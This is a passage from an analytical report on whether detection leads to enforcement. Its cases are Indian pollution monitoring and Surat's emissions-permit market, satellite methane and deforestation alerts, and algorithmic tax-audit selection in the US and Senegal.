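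Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices. They found that under the GPCB's usual practice, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, the inspections the GPCB chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If that is right, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would increase the pollution reduction from inspections by only about a third. The threefold difference comes from a model, not a direct comparison of two groups of plants, but it fits the experiment's weak result.

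The model also indicated that the GPCB had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An earlier experiment in Gujarat supported this. Plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to report on their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the same four economists found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when true emissions were typically higher. When the economists changed the auditors' incentives, the reports became more truthful and the plants reduced their pollution.

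More accurate audit reports therefore reduced pollution, at least when the regulator was ready to act on them, and reduced it most where they made a severe penalty more likely. According to Greenstone's brief, the reductions came mainly from the most polluting plants, and firms responded more strongly to accurate reports on water pollution, which the GPCB was much more likely to punish.

### Live readings from the chimney

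A continuous emissions monitoring system is a device in a chimney that measures particulate matter around the clock and sends the readings to a server. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the devices in Surat, an industrial city where most of the sampled plants made textiles. Each plant had to buy its own device, usually for $2,800 to $4,200. More than 70% of plants were over the legal limit at the start.

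After a pilot with 11 plants, the researchers randomly assigned the rest of their 373 plants to install the devices in three phases. The main comparison is between 141 plants that had to install them early and 139 that had to install them last.

The plants could cheat on calibration, the step that converts a device's raw signal into an amount of dust. A 2017 GPCB audit found that devices calibrated by the plants showed less pollution than earlier manual inspections had suggested. Independent calibrations then showed that true emissions were much higher. After this correction the readings tracked manual samples closely, so the GPCB had good information by the time it began to use them.

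In 2018 the GPCB adopted a fixed series of responses. Each week it listed the five plants with the worst emissions, provided they had exceeded the limit, and a plant that stayed on the list faced a stronger response every week.

| How long a plant had been among the five worst | Response by the GPCB's regional office |
|---|---|
| One week | Automatic text message and email |
| Two weeks in a row | Automatic email and a letter |
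| Three weeks in a row | Meeting with the plant |
| Four weeks in a row | Site visit and a manual sample from the chimney |
| Manual sample above the legal limit | Formal notice requiring the plant to show why the GPCB should not act against it |

A parallel series covered plants that sent too little data. Plants could check their own figures on a website, and the GPCB held workshops on how to stay off the list.

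The system worked as a means of detection. By June 2019, 97% of treated plants were sending live data to the regulator, and no control plants were. But pollution did not differ significantly between the two groups. In manual samples at the end of the study, treated plants emitted about 20 milligrams per cubic metre less than control plants, with a standard error of 29 and an average of 185. When the researchers used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very dirty plants, treated plants emitted about 5% more, with a standard error of roughly 10%. Treated plants were also five percentage points less likely to comply, but that difference was not significant either.

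Surveyors who graded the darkness of smoke from outside 253 plants also found no effect. Treated plants did not install significantly more pollution-control equipment or spend significantly more on running it.

The test has several weaknesses. By the end, 40% of the control plants had also installed the devices, although few had calibrated them. If owning a device leads a plant to pollute less, the comparison understates the effect. Average concentrations across the whole sample fell from 338 to 185 milligrams during the study. The two groups ended up close to each other, so both must have become much cleaner. Something other than live reporting probably caused most of that fall, and the devices themselves may have contributed.

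The study was also small and short. The researchers had planned for 350 plants, enough to detect a fall of about 20%, but their main estimate uses 240. The GPCB made its first site visits under the new system in September 2018, and the final survey began that December, so the strongest responses had little time to take effect. By the end, 21% of treated plants had closed, compared with 12% of control plants, which may have made the remaining plants in the two groups less comparable.

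Another analysis of the staggered rollout makes a large hidden effect less likely. In an online appendix to their later work, Greenstone and colleagues compared plants that had to install early with those that had to later, using manual samples from the GPCB's regular inspections of 197 plants. The estimated effect on emissions was 0.4 milligrams, against an average of 143, although the standard error was 24.

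### Readings that could not support a penalty

The law allowed the GPCB to see the live readings but not to punish a plant because of them. Only a sample that an inspector had collected by hand could justify a sanction. Inspectors could use the readings to decide where to go, but then had to prove the violation again.

A monitor that recorded emissions every minute raised the detection probability to nearly 100%, but a sanction still required a visit, a sample over the limit and a decision to penalize. The GPCB planned visits only for plants that had been among the five worst for four weeks running. In a group of more than 100 plants, most of which had started out over the limit, the sixth-worst plant faced no response. As under the GPCB's earlier inspections, only the extreme polluters faced much risk of a penalty.

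The sequence also gave plants plenty of warning of a site visit, which came after two weeks of messages, a letter and a meeting. A manual sample covers about half an hour, and most plants already had equipment that they were not fully using. A plant could run it properly when the inspector arrived, then go back to its old habits. The live readings would show this, but the GPCB could not use them as evidence.

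Greenstone and colleagues suggested that firms had not changed their behaviour because the regulation had not changed. They also blamed the lack of a structured method for acting on the data. The second explanation is harder to accept, because the GPCB had a structured method, with written criteria and a timetable, but the readings alone could not trigger a penalty. The researchers had no inspection data, so they could not check whether the GPCB had at least used the readings to choose better targets.

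The regulator had some reason to insist on manual samples. Plants owned the devices and paid the vendors who installed them, and the 2017 audit had shown that the calibrations could not be trusted. Fining plants based on such readings would have favored those that cheated over those that calibrated honestly. But manual evidence also had problems, since the private auditors paid by plants had reported false figures too.

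In 2014 India's national pollution regulator required large plants in 17 industries to install continuous monitors. Regulators largely do not use the readings in enforcement because, as in Surat, the readings can guide inspectors but cannot legally support a sanction. In AI monitoring, the legal status of a flag can therefore matter as much as its accuracy. For example, someone on the ground may still have to confirm a satellite alert about a gas leak.

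### Permits, deposits and preset fines

The GPCB and the economists then designed a system in which the readings did have legal consequences. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes the world's first market in permits to emit particulate matter, which opened in Surat in September 2019 after two practice rounds with fake money. All 318 plants in the experiment had to install the sensors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the old limit and inspections.

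The market worked in rounds of four to six weeks, called compliance periods. The GPCB first capped the total weight of dust that all the plants in the market could emit. It then issued permits, each allowing a plant to emit one kilogram. Plants received 80% of the permits free, in proportion to the size of their boilers and heaters, and the GPCB auctioned the rest. Plants could buy and sell permits among themselves during the period, mostly at a weekly auction, for between 5 and 100 rupees each. Unused permits expired at the end of the period.

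Before trading started, each plant had to pay the GPCB a deposit, which was 200,000 rupees (about 2,800 dollars) for most plants. When a period ended, plants had one more week to buy any permits they lacked. The GPCB then compared the emissions recorded by each plant's sensor with the permits the plant held. A plant that was short paid 200 rupees for every missing kilogram, twice the maximum price of a permit. The GPCB took the fine from the deposit, which the plant then had to top up.

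Under the final cap, a plant might receive 840 free permits and emit 1,090 kilograms in a 30-day period, both close to the average. It would need 250 more permits, which would cost 2,750 rupees at 11 rupees each. If it didn't buy them, it would lose 50,000 rupees from its deposit, or 200 rupees per missing permit. By Becker's condition, a risk-neutral plant would buy the permits as long as the chance of paying the fine was above 5.5% (11 / 200). Even at 16 rupees, the highest price the market reached, a chance above 8% would have been enough.

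The deposit made the actual chance far higher than that, because this design settles every step of follow-through in advance. The sensor records emissions continuously, and review is a subtraction. Under the market rules, the reading counts as proof and a formula sets the fine, which the GPCB can take from money it already holds. The cost of this automated penalty to the regulator hardly depends on how many plants incur it. If 50 plants had come up short in the same month, each would still have paid in full, as long as its deposit covered the fine. That removes most of the risk of enforcement swamping.

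A plant could still have tried to avoid paying by turning off its sensor, so the GPCB replaced missing readings with estimates that got higher as more data went missing.

| Share of the week's data that a plant sent | Emissions the GPCB assumed for the missing time |
|---|---|
| More than 95% | The plant's own average for the week |
| 80–95% | A level the plant exceeded only a quarter of the time that week |
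| 50–80% | A level it exceeded only a tenth of the time that week |
| 1–50% | A level it exceeded only a tenth of the time in the three months before the period |
| Less than 1% | A flat 8.08 kilograms an hour |

At the flat rate, a plant that sent nothing for 30 days would need permits for about 5,800 kilograms, more than five times the average plant's share of the final cap. The rule was weaker against brief gaps. A plant that switched its sensor off for one day a week would still send 86% of its data, and the GPCB would assume fairly high emissions for the missing day. The plant would need more permits than if it had reported an ordinary day, but fewer than if it had reported its dirtiest one.

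### Near-complete compliance and less dust

Two plants emitted more than their permits covered in the first period, and the GPCB fined both. One emitted 3,928 kilograms with permits for 3,456. It paid the 94,400 rupees due under the rules and topped up its deposit. The other emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456, and had never posted its deposit. The GPCB ordered it to close. The plant then paid the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost, and the GPCB let it reopen after two weeks.

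The second case shows that the system still relied on older powers. The automatic fine worked on plants that had paid a deposit, but dealing with a plant that refused to pay one required an official with the authority to shut it down. The GPCB could do this with one plant, but if 50 had refused, it would have had the same capacity problem as any other regulator.

Over ten compliance periods, plants held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants met the old limit. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance to the early fines and to a rule that left officials no discretion over the amount. The two percentages measure different things, because a plant in the market could comply by buying permits instead of cutting its emissions, whereas the old limit applied to each plant's own emissions.

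The 99% compliance rate also reflects some leniency. When the market reopened in December 2020 after a COVID-19 shutdown, many plants were still closed and sent no data, so the rule for replacing missing data assigned them high emissions. They appealed, and the GPCB gave them extra permits. Without those permits, the overall rate would have been 97%, and 37 plants, nearly a quarter of the market, would have been fined, many of them for smoke they had not produced. Penalties imposed without prior review require someone to hear appeals, and that work grows quickly when a government fines individuals automatically.

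Plants in the market also emitted less dust than the control plants. The researchers put the reduction at 20% to 30%. Their estimates range from 0.18 to 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or reductions of about 16% to 27%, depending mostly on how they filled in missing readings. All are statistically significant.

The result depends on how much plants polluted when their sensors weren't sending data. Control plants sent less data, especially at first, though by the end plants were reporting over 85% of the time on average. In an appendix, the researchers assumed that during the gaps control plants polluted at their average rate, while plants in the market polluted at a level they otherwise exceeded only a tenth of the time. The estimated reduction then shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant. A somewhat milder assumption leaves it at about 17%. The harsher assumption is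 not absurd, because plants in the market could pay less by unplugging a sensor on a dirty day.

Plants in the market mostly seem to have made better use of devices they already owned, as they could have done during the earlier inspection experiment. The market did not lead them to spend more on new equipment. The researchers estimate that it lowered the running costs of pollution control by 11% for the same level of emissions, because plants that could cut dust cheaply cut more and sold their permits to others. They calculate that expanding the market to every plant in Surat that burns solid fuel would bring health benefits worth at least 25 times its cost, which includes about 5,000 dollars a year per plant for monitoring.

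### Separating penalties from prices

Of the three experiments, the market experiment gives the best evidence that follow-through matters, because plants in both groups had sensors. Regulators could see roughly as much about a control plant as about a plant in the market, at least in the later periods, so detection cannot explain most of the difference between the groups. The earlier sensor experiment changed what the regulator could see but left the penalties alone. Its logarithmic estimate is hard to reconcile with a fall in pollution of more than about 14%, which is smaller than any of the main estimates for the market. The comparison is only approximate because one study measured the concentration of pollution in a brief sample and the other measured its total weight.

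The whole reduction can't be credited to the fines, though, because plants in the market faced several changes at once. The GPCB regulated the total weight of their dust instead of its concentration, fined them by a preset rule, let them trade permits, and set a cap that it tightened from 280 tonnes a month to 170 over the first four periods. Separating the effect of the penalties from that of the prices would have required a group of plants that faced sensor-based fines under the old limit without a market, and there was none.

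The price of a permit gives even a clean plant a reason to pollute less. Under the old limit, a plant emitting 140 milligrams gained nothing by going down to 100. In the market, each kilogram it didn't emit left it with a permit to sell or one fewer to buy. About two thirds of the plants already met the old limit before the market opened, so even perfect enforcement would have required changes from only the remaining third. Some of the fall in emissions probably came from the plants that already complied.

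The size of the reduction also depended heavily on the cap the GPCB chose, because total emissions could not rise far above it once plants were reliably complying. The GPCB set the first cap too high because it lacked good data. It lowered the cap after learning from the sensors how much plants emitted, and from the low price of permits that cutting pollution was cheap. With equally reliable fines but a looser cap, compliance would have been similar and pollution higher.

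Still, the prices would not have worked without the penalties. A permit is worth buying only if emitting without one costs more, so if plants had expected the GPCB to ignore shortfalls, permits would have been close to worthless. The fines may also have been easier to impose because trading kept the cost of complying low. Under the old regime, the GPCB's strongest sanction was closing a factory, which it rarely did because closure was so drastic. A fine that rises by 200 rupees for each kilogram emitted without a permit is much easier to apply to an ordinary violator.

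Officials' judgement was valuable in the inspection experiment, but the market succeeded partly by removing it. These findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Scarce inspections require someone to decide where they will do most good, and the GPCB did this about three times as well as chance. But when a sensor covers every plant and a rule sets the fine, there is nothing to ration, and discretion mainly gives plants a reason to hope for an exception.

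Chimney dust is easier to penalize automatically than most violations because the harm is measured in kilograms and an engineer can check the sensor against a manual sample. A flag for deceptive website design is closer to an opinion, so attaching an automatic fine to it would speed up the punishment of false positives as well as real violations.

Even in Surat, it took years of legal and technical work before the regulator could use the readings for enforcement. The economists proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, a national panel drafted technical standards for the sensors in 2013, and the state government formally established the market in 2019. The economists who evaluated the market also helped design it and sat on the committee overseeing it, so another regulator may not find it as easy to run. The GPCB was satisfied enough to bring the control plants into the market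 in September 2022 and to open a second market in Ahmedabad, Gujarat's largest city, a year later. Any test of preset fines without trading would now need a different group of factories.

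## Satellite alerts: methane leaks and forest clearing

Satellites can measure some kinds of damage without any help from the firm that causes it. Plants in Surat could tamper with the calibration of their sensors because they owned them, but an oil company doesn't control the satellites that monitor it. Two large alert systems rely on satellites, one for methane leaks around the world and one for forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon. They differ in who receives the alerts and what the recipients can do next. In Brazil, what recipients could do changed several times while the alerts continued.

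### From a satellite image to an email

Methane, the main component of natural gas, causes about a third of today's global warming. It does not stay in the atmosphere for long, so stopping a leak brings a quick benefit. In 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which sends governments and companies free alerts about very large leaks.

*Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a 2026 guide by the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes how UNEP's methane observatory uses data from 35 satellites. Some scan wide areas at low resolution and pick out regions with high methane, or single plumes of more than 10 tonnes an hour. Others have pixels about 30 metres across and can trace a plume to a particular facility.

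An AI algorithm scans every new image for possible plumes. At least two specialists independently check each candidate, taking into account cloud, smoke, wind direction and earlier detections at the same site. Analysts match confirmed plumes with databases of oil and gas facilities and their owners. The observatory then emails the government concerned, usually one to seven days after detection. The email gives the coordinates, the estimated emission rate, the likely operator and an image of the plume.

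The IEA tells officials that detections are "very rarely wrong", although alert emails sometimes name the wrong operator. UNEP's specialists remove most false positives before an alert goes out, so the governments and companies that receive it are the ones short of capacity.

Even a correct alert does not prove that a company broke the law. The company may have vented gas during planned maintenance or with a permit, and only the national authorities can decide whether that was legal.

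### Alerts answered and leaks fixed

UNEP publishes the share of alerts that receive a response. In UNEP's *An Eye on Methane* (2024), it was just over 1%. A year later it was 12%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). In June 2026, UNEP (2026) put it at 13%.

| Date | Alerts sent so far | Share answered | Sources confirmed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
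| Late 2024 | over 1,200 | just over 1% | not given |
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25 (by the end of the year) |
| June 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |
| November 2026 | not given | not given | 46 |

The number of unanswered alerts has grown even though the response rate has risen. If each percentage covers every alert sent by that date, about 1,200 alerts had no answer in late 2024, about 3,100 in October 2025 and about 4,350 in June 2026. UNEP has also begun sending alerts about coal mines and waste sites.

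UNEP counts an alert as having received a response when somebody investigates it and sends information back. The IEA notes that this does not necessarily mean anyone acted to stop the leak. For example, an operator that looks for the source and reports finding nothing counts as having responded.

Confirmed fixes are a stricter measure, because the observatory counts a fix only if continued satellite monitoring no longer detects emissions at the site. By November 2026 it had confirmed 46 fixes in 13 countries, five of them since June, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). That is fewer than one for every hundred alerts, but this ratio understates the share of leaking sites fixed, because alerts count plumes and one site can produce dozens.

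The response rate mainly shows whether anybody is dealing with the alerts. New Energy World reports that higher rates go with more action to stop leaks, but that low rates do not always mean indifference, since some countries face technical barriers. UNEP now wants countries to reach an 80% response rate by 2030. A government could meet that target just by answering emails, so a better target would be the number of leaks fixed, and preferably the tonnes of methane stopped.

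UNEP can send the alert, offer technical help, keep monitoring the site, and publish the data 30 days later, along with whether anyone replied. Any order or fine has to come from a national or provincial authority under its own law.

### What the responsive countries do differently

Only ten countries had reached an 80% response rate by June 2026. The IEA names Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen among those that answer almost every alert. Its guide draws on the experience of countries that have responded well, and its first recommendation is to name a focal point, an official or institution that receives the alerts.

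Nearly a third of emission sources get a response in countries whose government has named a focal point. The rate is 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts without having a focal point, and nine of them have never answered. For all 14, the email goes to the diplomat who represents the country at UNEP, in the hope that it will reach somebody who can call the operator.

Part of that gap probably exists because governments that already want to cut methane are more likely to name a contact. Even if every country responded at the average rate of those with a contact, two thirds of sources would still get no response.

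The guide's second element is a procedure whose deadlines depend on the size of the leak and whether it has happened before. For the most urgent cases, an official opens a file within 24 hours of the alert and contacts the likely operator within another 24. The operator has ten days to find the source and return a form explaining the cause and any repair. The official then has ten days to check the form and, if necessary, inspect the site, and eight more to record the case and report to UNEP. The whole process takes 30 days for these cases, 60 for the next level and 90 for the rest.

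The deadlines are voluntary, and the IEA advises governments to give their contacts enough staff and clear legal authority to demand answers and repairs. A case in Neuquén, an oil and gas province in Argentina, shows why. After an alert, the operator reported on the event to the provincial authorities. Inspectors visited the site and found that, contrary to its report, the company had released gas without burning it. Companies in Neuquén need a permit to vent gas. The authorities gave this one two days to submit proper authorisation, and ten days to stop venting and install a remote ignition system. Within weeks, satellite images showed a working flare and no further emissions.

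Without the inspection, the operator's first account could have counted as a response and the case might have ended there. Many governments have named someone at the national oil company as their contact, which raises the same problem because that person, though able to get a valve repaired quickly, is reporting on their own employer.

Two cases support the idea that alerts can lead firms to fix leaks without the threat of a penalty. In Kazakhstan, an operator found a leaking valve by looking, listening and testing with soap foam, and quickly repaired it. In Yemen, the national oil company traced a large plume to several valves and fixed some of them with the parts it had. Operators often have their own reasons to stop a leak, since they cannot sell gas that escapes.

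### The US Super Emitter Program

The United States went further than UNEP by writing satellite alerts into law. Under the Super Emitter Program, part of the methane rules that the EPA finalized in 2023, approved outside groups could report very large leaks from oil and gas sites to the agency. The EPA would pass the reports to the operators, who were legally required to investigate and report back. MARS has no authority to compel a response.

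That duty may not last, because in October 2026 the EPA said it would propose rescinding the programme, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*. Later that month President Trump announced a wider plan to scale back the 2023 rules and said it would save the industry billions, as NPR reported in *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026). A proposal does not repeal a rule, but an operator that expects the repeal has little reason to spend money on complying.

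Satellites, aircraft and ground sensors will keep measuring the leaks, as Spark Climate Solutions points out. If the repeal succeeds, detection in the United States will be as good as before, but the federal obligation to follow up on the leaks will end.

### Brazil's forest alerts

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, has run a deforestation alert system called DETER for the Amazon since 2004. DETER compares new satellite images with older ones and sends the coordinates of freshly cleared patches of forest to Ibama, the federal environmental enforcement agency. The early version used images with pixels about 250 metres across and could detect only clearings larger than about 25 hectares.

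Before DETER, Ibama relied heavily on tip-offs, and its officers often arrived long after the clearing was over. Officers who catch people in the act can seize or destroy their chainsaws and tractors. A fine for an old clearing is a much weaker penalty, because land ownership in the Amazon is often unclear and offenders seldom pay.

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in the year to July 2004 to about 4,600 in the year to July 2012. DETER accounts for at most part of this decline, because over the same years the government also created protected areas and restricted farm credit, and beef and soy prices changed.

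Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used clouds to isolate the effect of enforcement on deforestation. DETER's satellites could not see through cloud, so a municipality with an unusually cloudy year got fewer alerts, regardless of how much its farmers wanted to clear. The economists first measured how much clouds reduced the number of fines Ibama issued in a municipality, and then whether municipalities that got fewer fines for this reason lost more forest the following year.

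The method requires that clouds affect later clearing only through enforcement. Rain could violate this, because cloudy places are also wet and wet weather affects farming, so the economists controlled for rainfall and temperature. They found that monitoring and enforcement substantially reduced deforestation, and that illegal clearing did not simply move to neighbouring municipalities. In an earlier version from 2013, they estimated that the policy had saved about 59,500 square kilometres of forest from 2007 to 2011. The actual loss in those years was 41,500 square kilometres, so by that estimate it would have been about 2.4 times as large without the policy.

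The clouds reduced both alerts and officers' visits, so the study measures the value of alerts that someone acts on, not what alerts alone would have achieved.

### Fewer officers, then embargoes by satellite

Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, lost about half of its field inspectors during the 2010s. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019, was openly hostile to environmental fines. That year his government required Ibama to offer offenders a conciliation hearing before it pursued a fine. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that officials had held only five hearings since the new system began, leaving most penalties stalled.

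INPE kept producing alerts throughout, using better satellites than in 2004. In 2022 MapBiomas, a Brazilian network that checks deforestation alerts against high-resolution images and official records, found that more than 97% of the alerts since 2019 had led to no recorded enforcement action. Clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2021, the most in 15 years.

Apart from the cut in enforcement, the president's public support for opening up the Amazon may also have encouraged clearing. Still, deforestation had nearly tripled since 2012 even though detection had improved, which would be hard to explain if alerts alone had much effect on people who clear forest for profit. Unlike the operator in Kazakhstan, they already know what they are doing and gain from it.

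After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in 2023, Ibama sent more officers into the field and used remote embargoes much more often. Officials compare satellite images with the register in which landowners declare their boundaries, then bar the use of illegally cleared land without visiting it. Once Ibama publishes an embargo, banks have to refuse farm loans for the property, and slaughterhouses that check the embargo list stop buying its cattle.

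An embargo avoids two of the weakest steps in follow-through. Officials do not have to visit each clearing, and the landowner suffers a loss even if Ibama never collects a fine. Banks and meat buyers do much of the enforcement through their ordinary business. As in Surat's emissions market, a remote reading can support a sanction, although in Brazil an official still decides each case.

Deforestation fell to about 5,800 square kilometres in the year to July 2025, half the figure for 2022 and the lowest since 2014. Nobody knows how much of the drop came from remote embargoes, because officers resumed raids at the same time. Embargoes depend on a register that landowners fill in themselves, and they do little against people who clear public land without declaring it. Ranchers can also evade them by selling cattle from an embargoed farm through one with a clean record.

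People who clear forest have also adapted to DETER. Large clearings made up a shrinking share of the total after 2004, which is consistent with some people keeping their plots below the 25 hectares the early system could detect. This is redesign in the sense used above, and INPE had to improve its satellites' resolution to detect the smaller clearings.

### Similar detection, different follow-through

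DETER and MARS both turn satellite images into coordinates within days, and people check the results. DETER's alerts went to an agency that could send officers to destroy a tractor, while most MARS alerts go to governments with no procedure for dealing with them. The clearest evidence that this difference matters comes from Brazil alone, where the alerts continued under several governments, but deforestation fell when officials acted on them and rose when officials largely stopped doing so.

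The number of alerts also affects how many get a response. Brazil answers nearly all its methane alerts, yet for years it took no action on almost all its forest alerts. One competent office can answer a modest number of methane emails, but MapBiomas has counted tens of thousands of deforestation alerts a year. A response rate close to 100% may therefore reflect how few alerts a country receives as much as how well it is organised.

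Supporters of methane alerts can argue that ignored alerts waste little and that fixing even a few leaks does a great deal of good. The figures partly support this. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades, and UNEP compares the short-term effect to taking half a million cars off the road each year. The five fixes confirmed between June and November 2026 stopped about 125,000 tonnes of methane, which UNEP equates to the annual emissions of nearly 2.5 million cars. UNEP puts the benefit of all the fixes at 26 million cars, or about 1.3 million tonnes at the same conversion rate.

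For comparison, satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes of methane from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024, according to the IEA. UNEP's total may include several years of avoided emissions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the 46 repairs have done far more good than their number suggests and justify the cost of sending several thousand emails.

The reply is a much weaker defence of ignoring the rest. Suppose there are 100 leaks, of which ten emit 10 tonnes an hour and 90 emit 1 tonne an hour. Fixing the ten largest would cut the total of 190 tonnes an hour by more than half, while fixing ten at random would cut it by about 10% on average. A small number of repairs is enough only if they include the largest leaks, and at present the choice depends mostly on which governments respond to the alerts.

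The repaired leaks do not seem to have been unusually large. UNEP reported that the 19 leaks repaired in 2025 had been releasing a combined 1,200 tonnes a day, an average of about 2.6 tonnes an hour each. By the IEA's figures, that falls in the middle half of the events MARS detects, and the top quarter are above 5 tonnes an hour. Ibama appears to have been better at targeting large cases. Its actions between 2019 and 2022 covered less than 3% of the alerts but somewhat more than a tenth of the cleared area, because officials went after the bigger clearings.

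Very large leaks also account for a minority of methane emissions, a scientist at UNEP's observatory told Eos. Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that efforts to limit methane had so far had little effect on global emissions. The repairs are worthwhile, but they do not deter other companies from ignoring their alerts. This lack of deterrence matters little when a leak is accidental and the company would like to sell the gas, but it matters a lot when the company saves money by venting, as the operator in Neuquén may have done until inspectors arrived.

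## Algorithms that choose which taxpayers to audit

Which methane leaks get repaired depends mostly on which governments respond to alerts, whereas tax agencies choose their cases far more deliberately. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistics to choose them for more than half a century. In an audit, or examination, staff check a tax return against the taxpayer's records. The IRS audited about 780,000 of the more than 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, or roughly 0.5%, according to Stanford HAI (2023), an AI institute at Stanford University. With so few audits, choosing the right returns matters a great deal. In the worked example, better ranking raised sanctions from 100 to 180 without extra reviews. Tax audits are a good test of how much of that gain an agency can achieve in practice.

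### Scoring returns and auditing at random

Since 1969 the IRS has scored individual returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). A higher score means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. Staff review returns from the highest score down and decide which items on each one to question, a step called classification. About 29% of the field audits that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 came from DIF scores, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

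To build such a score, the IRS has to know which past returns contained errors. Its ordinary audits are a poor guide because staff chose those returns on suspicion. If the IRS audited restaurants often and dentists rarely, its records would show many cheating restaurants, and a model trained on them would select more restaurants for audit, regardless of how much dentists cheated. So the IRS also runs the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of taxpayers, and fits the DIF score to the results. These audits take up staff time and fall on many honest people, but they help the IRS choose later audits better.

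The IRS judges its audit choices by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the return. This is roughly one minus precision, so if 47% of audits end in no change, the other 53% found something to correct. Nearly half of the corporate audits that the IRS chose with an older scoring model and closed from 2015 to 2018 ended in no change. The no-change audits took staff time and burdened companies that may have done nothing wrong.

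The no-change rate can mislead because it counts a $100 error the same as a $1 million error. The IRS piloted a new model for selecting individual returns that would have brought in more tax per hour of audit, but with more no-change audits. By 2025, managers had not decided whether to use it. In a hypothetical example, one model picks 100 returns, of which 70 contain errors averaging $5,000, and another picks 100, of which 50 contain errors averaging $12,000. The second model leads to 20 more no-change audits but finds $600,000 instead of $350,000.

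The IRS already uses a different AI model for classification. It learns how the lines of a return usually relate to one another, predicts each line from the rest, and rates the lines furthest from their predicted values as the riskiest. An examiner gets the top three as suggestions. IRS managers told TIGTA that before the model, different employees had given different answers on the same returns. The model also let 14 employees move from classification to auditing, which the IRS expected to bring in about $26 million a year. This added enforcement capacity may be a more dependable benefit of AI than better detection.

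Unlike DIF, which learns from audit results, the newer models learn from current returns. They can find new kinds of unusual returns sooner, but an unusual return is not necessarily false. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its AI models selected returns better than the methods they replaced.

### The chance of an underpayment or its size

What a model predicts affects who gets audited. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black et al., 2022), a collaboration with the Treasury, used taxpayer records and both random and risk-based audits from 2010 to 2014. Replacing a simple model with a more flexible one that classified returns as likely or unlikely to contain an underpayment shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the size of the underpayment instead shifted audits back towards high-income taxpayers and raised more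 revenue.

Suppose a middle-income return has an 80% chance of containing a $2,000 underpayment, and a high-income return has a 30% chance of containing a $50,000 one. A model that predicts the chance of an underpayment selects the middle-income return, while one that predicts the amount selects the high-income return because its expected underpayment is $15,000, compared with $1,600 for the other.

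Accounting for audit time can reverse the choice again. If the simple return takes five hours to audit and the complicated one takes 100, the expected yield is $320 an hour for the simple return and $150 for the complicated one. An agency that is short of staff has strong reason to focus on return on investment, but Black and her co-authors warn that a narrow focus on it can undermine vertical equity, the fair distribution of tax burdens between people with different incomes.

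*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS does not use race to select audits. It does not record race either, so the researchers had to infer it, which is why they give a range. Much of the disparity comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers make 21% of the claims but face 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*.

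The IRS has reasons to audit EITC claims. In 2022, 32% of EITC payments were improper, though many of those were honest mistakes, and the average audit takes only five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. But Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity among claimants to a policy choice to give overclaimed credits priority over other kinds of underpayment. In their simulations, an algorithm that looked for the largest total underpayment while auditing the same number of EITC claimants would lower the Black share of audits and detect more noncompliance. It would also raise the cost of each audit and require more staff time, because more audits would deal with business income.

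### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

An algorithm can also choose worse than the officials it replaces. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Senegal's tax administration in which inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm looked for discrepancies and anomalies in newly digitised tax records. The plan registered for the trial (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2019) was to give inspectors the three main reasons for each of the algorithm's choices, so they would not have to start an audit with only a name.

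Audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, a common hope when such decisions are taken away from officials. In an earlier version of the paper, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Part of the gap may be due to audits that never took place. But the researchers calculated that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and concluded that the inspectors knew things about firms that were not in the data.

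The pollution inspectors in Gujarat also chose much better than chance. In both places officials knew the firms they regulated and the records were poor. Algorithms have done better where records are good. In Italy, researchers calculated that replacing the 10% least productive audits with ones chosen by a trained algorithm would raise detected evasion by 38%, according to the IGC's *Intelligent taxation*. New York City combined city databases to choose which buildings to inspect for illegal and dangerous subdivision. When inspectors followed complaints, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases, and the new method raised that to more than 70%.

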